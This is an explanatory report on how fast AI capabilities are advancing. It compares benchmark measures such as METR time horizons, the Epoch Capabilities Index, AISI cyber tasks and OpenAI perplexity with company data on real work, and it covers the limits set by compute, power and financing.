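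The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in pace. But the three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so training can reward correct ones. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

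The faster pace has since held roughly steady. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, based on 13 record-setting models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was 15 points a year. If the trend continues, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would be expected to score about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175.

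### Why single benchmarks fall so suddenly

Individual benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Under the ECI formula, a steady pace of improvement can produce a sudden jump in scores, though headlines often treat such a jump as a sign that AI has sped up.

A score rises from 10% to 90% as α_b(C_m − D_b) goes from −2.2 to 2.2, so the model has to gain 4.4/α_b units of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier improves by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores on a benchmark with a slope α_b of 8 would rise from 10% to 90% in one year, while a benchmark with a slope of 2.7 would take three. Models improve at the same rate in both cases, but the second benchmark takes longer because its questions vary more widely in difficulty.

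It's also hard to predict how long a new benchmark will remain a challenge for AI models. In late 2025, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult maths problems, was among the hardest benchmarks on the paper's scale. Ho and colleagues warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests, because hardly any models had done well on them. When nearly every score is close to zero, the data can't distinguish a test that is slightly too hard for current models from one that no model will pass for years.

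Scores also depend on the scaffold, or harness, and on how much computation the model is allowed to use. Many of the results in the ECI come from outside sources that didn't use the same harness for every model, so a company can raise its model's score by improving the harness alone. Correcting or replacing the questions can also raise or lower the score.

### Task lengths in hacking and other fields

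The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the task-length measure to hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The first estimate implies growth of a little under threefold a year, and the second nearly sixfold. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

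An estimate that nearly halves in three months can't be very stable, and AISI calls its set of tasks narrow. But the jump also showed up in AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. Two strong models are too few to establish a new doubling time, but the cyber range results make it harder to dismiss the jump as a quirk of the task set.

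In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* went beyond METR's own tasks and used nine existing benchmarks for which METR could estimate how long the questions take people. In competitive programming, school maths contests and graduate-level science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months, so METR's result on its own tasks was not unusual. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but they were growing at a similar rate.

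Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a separate method for this series, measuring how long the software runs between failures, and it is the only one of these series that comes from real-world use. It shows that AI doesn't double every few months on every task, but one example can't prove that real work lags behind tests.

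These estimates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so METR assumed it falls at the average rate found in its own tasks. The human times for one maths contest come from a researcher's judgement of how contestants should divide up three hours. For some tests, a time horizon would mean very little. Models did hardly any worse on questions about long videos, for example, than on questions about short ones. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make AI progress in general look faster than it is.

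### OpenAI's perplexity series

The perplexity measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 avoids tasks altogether. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki applies it to models after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn from a huge body of data. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a text the model has never seen, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

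log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. OpenAI links scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That is a serious drawback for planning, since planners can't tell from a forecast of perplexity what the model will be able to do.

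In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the published series, which covers 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the new rate continued, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 within about six months. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge in that range but doesn't know what they will be.

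The sevenfold figure is easy to misread because the starting pace was so low. On the fitted line, log-perplexity fell by less than 0.09 in nearly four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Most of OpenAI's gains in those years probably came from later phases of training, whose effects perplexity doesn't measure.

The series also comes from a single company, OpenAI, and the test text is a fixed sample of its own code. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code like this, the score could fall without an equal improvement elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no figures from other companies are available and that comparisons would be difficult, because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity is probably most useful as an early warning inside one company,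 where the test stays the same and the result is available before the company trains the model for particular tasks.

### Where the measures part company

The measures disagree most about 2026. The ECI stayed on its earlier trend at least until the summer, while AISI's cyber tasks and OpenAI's perplexity both improved faster than before. These results can all be right, since hacking may have improved more than the average skill, and a gain in pretraining may take time to appear in public models. Each series also includes so few models that chance could explain part of the difference. Until more results arrive, a doubling every four months is a reasonable estimate for software and mathematics, but there is much less basis for applying it to other kinds of work.

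| Measure | Unit | Rate | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working time at 50% success | Doubles about every 4 months (2023 to early 2026) | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero | 14 to 15 points a year since 2024 | A point has no fixed meaning in terms of work |
| AISI's cyber tasks | Length of task | Doubled every 8 months, then every 4.7, then faster | Narrow set of tasks |
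| METR's comparison of benchmarks | Estimated human time | Doubled every 2 to 6 months in programming, maths and science, and every 20 months in self-driving (2025) | Rough human times, and few fields |
| Score on a single benchmark | Share of questions solved | Saturates in 1 to 3 years | Can jump when the pace is steady |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Average of −ln p per token | Fell 0.022 a year, then 0.156 a year from February 2026 | Leaves out later training, and covers one company |

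## Why benchmark gains overstate gains in real work

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with criteria for success that a computer can check. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on each other and on other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI gives the example of someone coordinating five research projects and a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

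In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI completes the work their own staff give it. The tasks it could complete reliably were far shorter than benchmarks suggest. It is much less clear whether the length of these tasks is also growing more slowly than on benchmarks, and the growth rate matters more for plans several years ahead.

### How OpenAI scored its own agents

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how its research staff used coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code and carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The data cover most of their agent use.

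OpenAI took its tasks from requests that its staff happened to make, whereas METR wrote tasks for the purpose. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would have taken a person. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These choices may make the agents look more capable than they are. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work, and a classifier can mistake plausible work for correct work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes people must work hard to correct.

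Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the September figures include successes in which a person helped. On tasks of four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successes.

OpenAI's update of 18 November counts only the tasks that agents completed without help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had changed its method, so the new figures are not a direct continuation of the September series.

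Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures come from the November update. Its breakdown by kind of work covers August to mid-October. The rows mix broad categories with specific jobs.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
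|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose staff gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and work on software for running finished models. If monitoring went from 20% of requests to 60%, the average would rise from 36% to 57%, even though the agents used the same model.

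Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold down the average success rate. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of the gain, but doesn't say how much. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports this warning.

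### Sixteen minutes against nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the company data with benchmark-based predictions. He concluded that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted to METR's scale, were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

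OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of the 16 minutes. The two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, so they are one doubling apart. In October, the odds of success were 46 to 54 in the shorter group, or 0.85, and 35 to 65 in the longer one, or 0.54. Doubling the length therefore cut the odds by 37%. At 80% success the odds are 4. If the same relationship holds for shorter tasks, the number of halvings needed to get from 2.8 hours to the 80% horizon is

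ln(4 / 0.85) / ln(0.85 / 0.54) ≈ 3.4

That gives about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because he raised his to allow for faulty requests and this calculation doesn't. The calculation also extends a line through two points well beyond the data, but it shows that his figure is the right order of magnitude.

The Google figure is less well supported. Naam takes it from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, and the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is at least consistent with a modest view of what AI can do unaided. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and describes some parts as becoming automated while humans remain involved.

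The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. Nobody has measured an 80% horizon of nine hours, and a similar conversion from index points gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon 1.5 times as long as it should have been. If this conversion overestimates by the same factor, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI shrinks to about 22-fold.

### What could explain the gap

Some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and some attempts fail because a tool breaks. Benchmark designers try to remove such cases, but real work includes many of them. They have an especially large effect on the 80% horizon. Suppose that one in ten requests at OpenAI could not have succeeded. On the remaining requests, the October success rates would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If the share was one in five, the horizon would be 44 minutes,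 still far below nine hours. Naam made a similar allowance for OpenAI and found that it didn't change his overall conclusions.

The choice of human baseline probably explains more of the gap. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to the code take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field can be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the company's systems, a task it counts as 16 minutes might count as 160 on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

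Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which could widen or narrow the gap. They may do the quick, easy tasks themselves and give agents the problems they are stuck on, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Or they may delegate only what they expect an agent to manage. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

Counting only unaided successes makes sense for a comparison with METR's tests, in which nobody helps the model, but it understates how useful the agents are. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. It also asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but staff would be unlikely to give that answer if the agents worked only on 16-minute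 tasks.

### A delay or a slower trend

Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every T months, and the horizon for real work is always shorter by the same factor g. Real work then reaches any given task length later than the benchmark does, by

delay = T × log₂ g

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Someone who expected AI to do a certain job in early 2028 would now expect it in late 2029. The delay is 21 months if the gap is 41-fold, and only about seven if faster experts account for all but a threefold difference. A constant gap delays every date on the chart by the same amount and leaves the pace unchanged.

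Naam accepts this arithmetic and points out that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. He also makes a stronger claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

If real work has its own, longer doubling time Tᵣ, the gap grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/T − t/Tᵣ)

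For example, if benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons double every eight, a 33-fold gap between them grows to 93-fold after a year. The delay before real work catches up then gets longer as tasks get longer, so a fixed adjustment of 20 months soon becomes far too small.

We can test this with the OpenAI percentages for March and October, but the answer depends on how we interpret them. Doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by half in March and by 37% in October, so the curve had become flatter. The first two rows of the table below use a separate curve for each month. The third assumes that the difference was noise and that the steepness in both months was halfway between the two estimates.

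| Way of reading OpenAI's figures | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, separate curves | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, one steepness | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The first row supports Naam, and the third shows no slowdown. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would need a little over nine doublings to reach 80% success on tasks that take a person a working month. It would get there in late 2029 if each doubling took four months, and in 2041 if each took 19 months. Much of the disagreement about when AI will transform work could fall between those two dates, and the choice between them depends here on how to draw a curve through four percentages.

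The flatter October curve may reflect a real pattern. Agents may fail at a persistent share of short tasks because they lack background that every colleague knows, and a more capable model might lack it too. Reliability would then improve slowly while the longest tasks agents can complete kept getting longer. But both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, and Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's results are easier to predict when all models' curves are assumed to be equally steep. The 50% horizon needs much less extrapolation, and its growth is only slightly slower than the benchmark trend.

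Companies could also widen the gap by tuning models to do well on standard tests (benchmaxxing). iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes Google employees who doubt that Gemini 4 Argon's test results match what it can do. They say its programming is uneven and that it has problems building websites and apps. These complaints are weak evidence because they come from a few employees and concern one model, and other staff disagreed. But if benchmaxxing is spreading, benchmark scores will rise faster than usefulness.

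The gap between benchmark results and real work is well established, but it is not yet clear that the gap is widening. METR's tests provide some evidence that it isn't, since models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, though even the messier tasks were much neater than office work. When applying a benchmark trend to real software and research work, it is reasonable to allow for a delay of six months to two years, but risky to assume the delay will stay that short.

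### When checking costs more than the work

An agent that can complete a task doesn't always save time, because people have to explain the task to it and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent completes it 46% of the time. Before counting explaining and checking, the agent saves an average of 83 minutes. If those take 20 minutes, the net saving is about an hour. If they take 90 minutes, using the agent loses about 7 minutes at the same success rate.

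Time horizons cannot show which case applies, because they don't measure how long people and agents take when they work together. METR times people working without AI and tests agents working without people, as a discussion published by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, points out.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. So people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

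The result applies to the tools of that time and to people working on familiar code, where experts are fastest and AI can add the least. Inexperience with the tools may also have contributed. In the AI Engineer discussion, an audience member recalled a Meta presentation that described a J-shaped curve, in which productivity falls while people learn a tool and then rises.

In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. AI likely helped most on those tasks. The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the newer figures don't reliably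 show how large the gain is.

The people who maintain a software project may reject an agent's code even when it works. SWE-bench Verified, the set of open-source problems mentioned earlier, counts a patch as correct if it passes automated tests. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review patches that had passed, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half. They have to work with the code afterwards, so they also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can revise a patch after review, so some of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable.

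According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers similarly complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. OpenAI also reports more code and experiments per researcher, but experiments are as much an input to research as a result of it. The company's computing power grew over the same period too, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

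The gap is probably widest in work that nobody can write a test for in advance. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with two unpublished AI papers. Their authors wrote down the main research questions, and agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

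The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews identified problems, they added caveats to the existing results instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although the instructions had encouraged them to use it.

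The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed at judging which results to trust and when to change plans, and a benchmark with a fixed question and an automatic score rarely tests those skills. More time didn't help either, since both agents stopped hours before the deadline.

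## What drives the pace and what could slow it

Doubling times describe past growth. Whether it continues depends on what companies put into their models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs: computation, better algorithms and data. Companies have to pay for the computation they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models.

### Effective compute

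Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

Suppose that this 15-fold growth gives three doublings of task length a year, or one every four months. Suppose also that task length depends only on effective compute, and that each doubling of task length needs the same percentage increase in it. If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, then

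doublings of task length per year = 3 × ln G / ln 15

If growth in computation falls from fivefold to twofold while efficiency still triples, G is 6 and the formula gives about two doublings a year, or one every six months. Progress slows by only a third because the algorithms keep improving.

That may be too optimistic, because efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over a decade, better algorithms made large training runs thousands of times more efficient, but very small runs perhaps only 20 times. If companies stopped scaling up, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too.

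*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore assumes that the two slow down together:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computation growth) × future computation growth

Fivefold growth in computation is 2.3 doublings a year, and twofold growth is one. If growth slowed from the first rate to the second, the doublings of task length would fall in proportion, from three a year to 1.3, or one every nine months. The paper applies this formula to OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030. The delays are longest for long tasks and high success rates, because AI would reach those milestones later, after more time in the period of slower growth.

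### How fast each input is growing

The table shows recent growth estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year | Range or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 5-fold | 4- to 6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | 2- to 6-fold, but far higher for catching up with older models |
| Reinforcement learning | No annual series | About 10-fold from o1 to o3, and again to GPT-5 |
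| Computing power for running models | 3.4-fold | 4.6-fold in one year for the work of agents |
| Data | No reliable estimate | Largely included in efficiency |
| Spending on computation | 3-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 |

Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, which together give about fivefold growth. But companies reveal little about their newest models, so it is uncertain whether the trend still holds. If it continued until 2030, the largest models would use about 3,000 times as much computation as in 2025. If costs also kept growing at their present rate, the successor to a $500 million training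 run in 2025 would cost about $260 billion in 2030.

Efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold a year, but questions what they measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, based on how much less computation newer models need to match older ones. Ho and colleagues tried a similar comparison and got results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They consider the method quite unreliable.

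Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, since a company can train a small model to imitate a large one. The higher estimates therefore reflect how quickly competitors can follow more than how quickly the leaders improve. If the 16-fold estimate did apply at the frontier, chips would matter less, and slowing the growth in computation from fivefold to twofold would lengthen a four-month doubling time only to about five months.

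Some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms comes from better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it does. Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as Beren can tell. Those companies spend much more on computation, and Beren doesn't have enough data to say how fast their spending on data is growing.

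### The case that reinforcement learning brought a one-off boost

Training computation has grown at a roughly constant rate since 2020, but the length of tasks AI can complete and the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since 2024. One explanation is that companies moved spending into reinforcement learning, which at first used so little computation that they could cheaply multiply the amount.

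Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total from 101 to 110, about 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, 5.5 times as much. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. On this view, the boost has to fade, and the doubling time should return towards the earlier seven months.

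Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, adds that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He compared two of OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much computation when answering questions raised its score on a maths contest from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

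xAI, the maker of Grok, indicated in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used as much computation as pretraining. Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from only a few points. Reinforcement learning methods have probably also improved since o1. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one.

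The Epoch Capabilities Index was still on its faster trend in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning still works as well as it did, because companies had also gone back to increasing pretraining. GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had room to train a bigger model. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen faster since February 2026, which is consistent with more pretraining. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. He thinks its strong results may partly reflect an increase in training computation that Anthropic can't keep repeating. So a second one-off boost may have followed the first, and we can't tell from Ord's argument whether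 there will be a third.

### The cost of running the models

Ord is also concerned that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from letting them write much longer workings before they answer, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. A company pays for training once but pays for this extra computation every time someone uses the model. If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to scale, longer workings are the main remaining way to improve results with more computation.

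Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the questions in the maths benchmark FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million tokens to match that score, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on them.

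The 2026 data support both sides. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which supports Epoch AI's reply. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that in May demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months, according to Todd. A business can expect to pay much less for what AI already does, but it may have to pay more for the newest models.

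### Chips, memory and power

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started at 20% and kept growing that much faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years.

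After that, the leading companies could increase their computing power only as fast as world supply grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. To keep the leading companies growing fourfold, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even if that doesn't happen, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips would still improve and companies could still do research with the computing power they had.

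Memory is a more immediate constraint. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends longer on this than on the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The speed at which the world's AI chips can read memory is growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power, so this bottleneck should ease and arithmetic eventually become the limit.

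Power takes longer to expand. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and sites that already have permits and a large grid connection are scarce. Epoch AI still expects the growth in training computation, cost and power to continue through 2030.

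### Who pays

The AI companies' revenue has so far grown about as fast as their spending on computation, or faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August. Their revenue can't keep tripling every year for long, because it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

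The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are under more financial pressure. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending, the companies would then have to use savings, borrow or issue shares. All five were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

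Financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The report traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI's conclusion depends on suppliers such as Broadcom continuing to offer guarantees, and they might stop if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

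Analysts nonetheless expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

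| Limit | When it is expected to bind | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for running models | 2026, if not already | Epoch AI |
| Cheap growth in reinforcement learning | After one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 | Ord |
| Cloud companies' own cash | Third quarter of 2026 for the five together, but 2028 for Microsoft | Epoch AI |
| Length of training runs, which stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months | Around 2027 (2025 to 2029) | Epoch AI |
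| Capital spending | Levels off from 2027 | Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard |
| Leading companies' share of world computing power | Within a few years, perhaps by 2029 | Epoch AI |
| Power for training | Not before 2030 | Epoch AI |

Most of these limits would slow growth without ending it. Training runs, for example, have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If training runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, computation would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a four-month doubling time would become about four and a half months.

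If capital spending stopped growing, the effect would be much larger. With chip performance per dollar improving 49% a year, computing power would eventually grow about 1.5-fold a year. The length of tasks AI can complete would then double about every seven months if efficiency still tripled each year, or about every 16 months if all progress slowed in proportion to growth in computing power. Deliberate pauses could slow progress further, while AI's contribution to research could offset some of the slowdown.

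## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor training. This could start the feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI was the main cause. This is the best outside evidence so far, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting material from the public version.

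### When the loop sustains itself

AI can help with research without setting off a runaway process. Suppose a company has just doubled its models' research ability. The next doubling will probably need more research than the last one, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. It comes sooner only if research has sped up by more than enough to make up for that:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = d / u^λ

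Here u is the factor by which the better model raises the output of research labour. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour in research progress. The remaining weight goes to computing power for experiments, which stays fixed in this formula. The next doubling needs d times as much research as the last one.

If u is 4 and λ is one half, research goes twice as fast. At that speed, the next doubling takes three quarters as long as the last one if d is 1.5, and one and a half times as long if d is 3.

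The loop sustains itself only if the ratio is 1 or less. At a ratio of three quarters, a doubling that took four months would be followed by one that took three months, then one that took two and a quarter. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 16 months, but some physical limit would stop the process long before that. If the ratio is above 1, AI still speeds up research for a while, but the effect fades. A company whose progress has doubled in speed could therefore be in either situation.

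### What METR found at Anthropic

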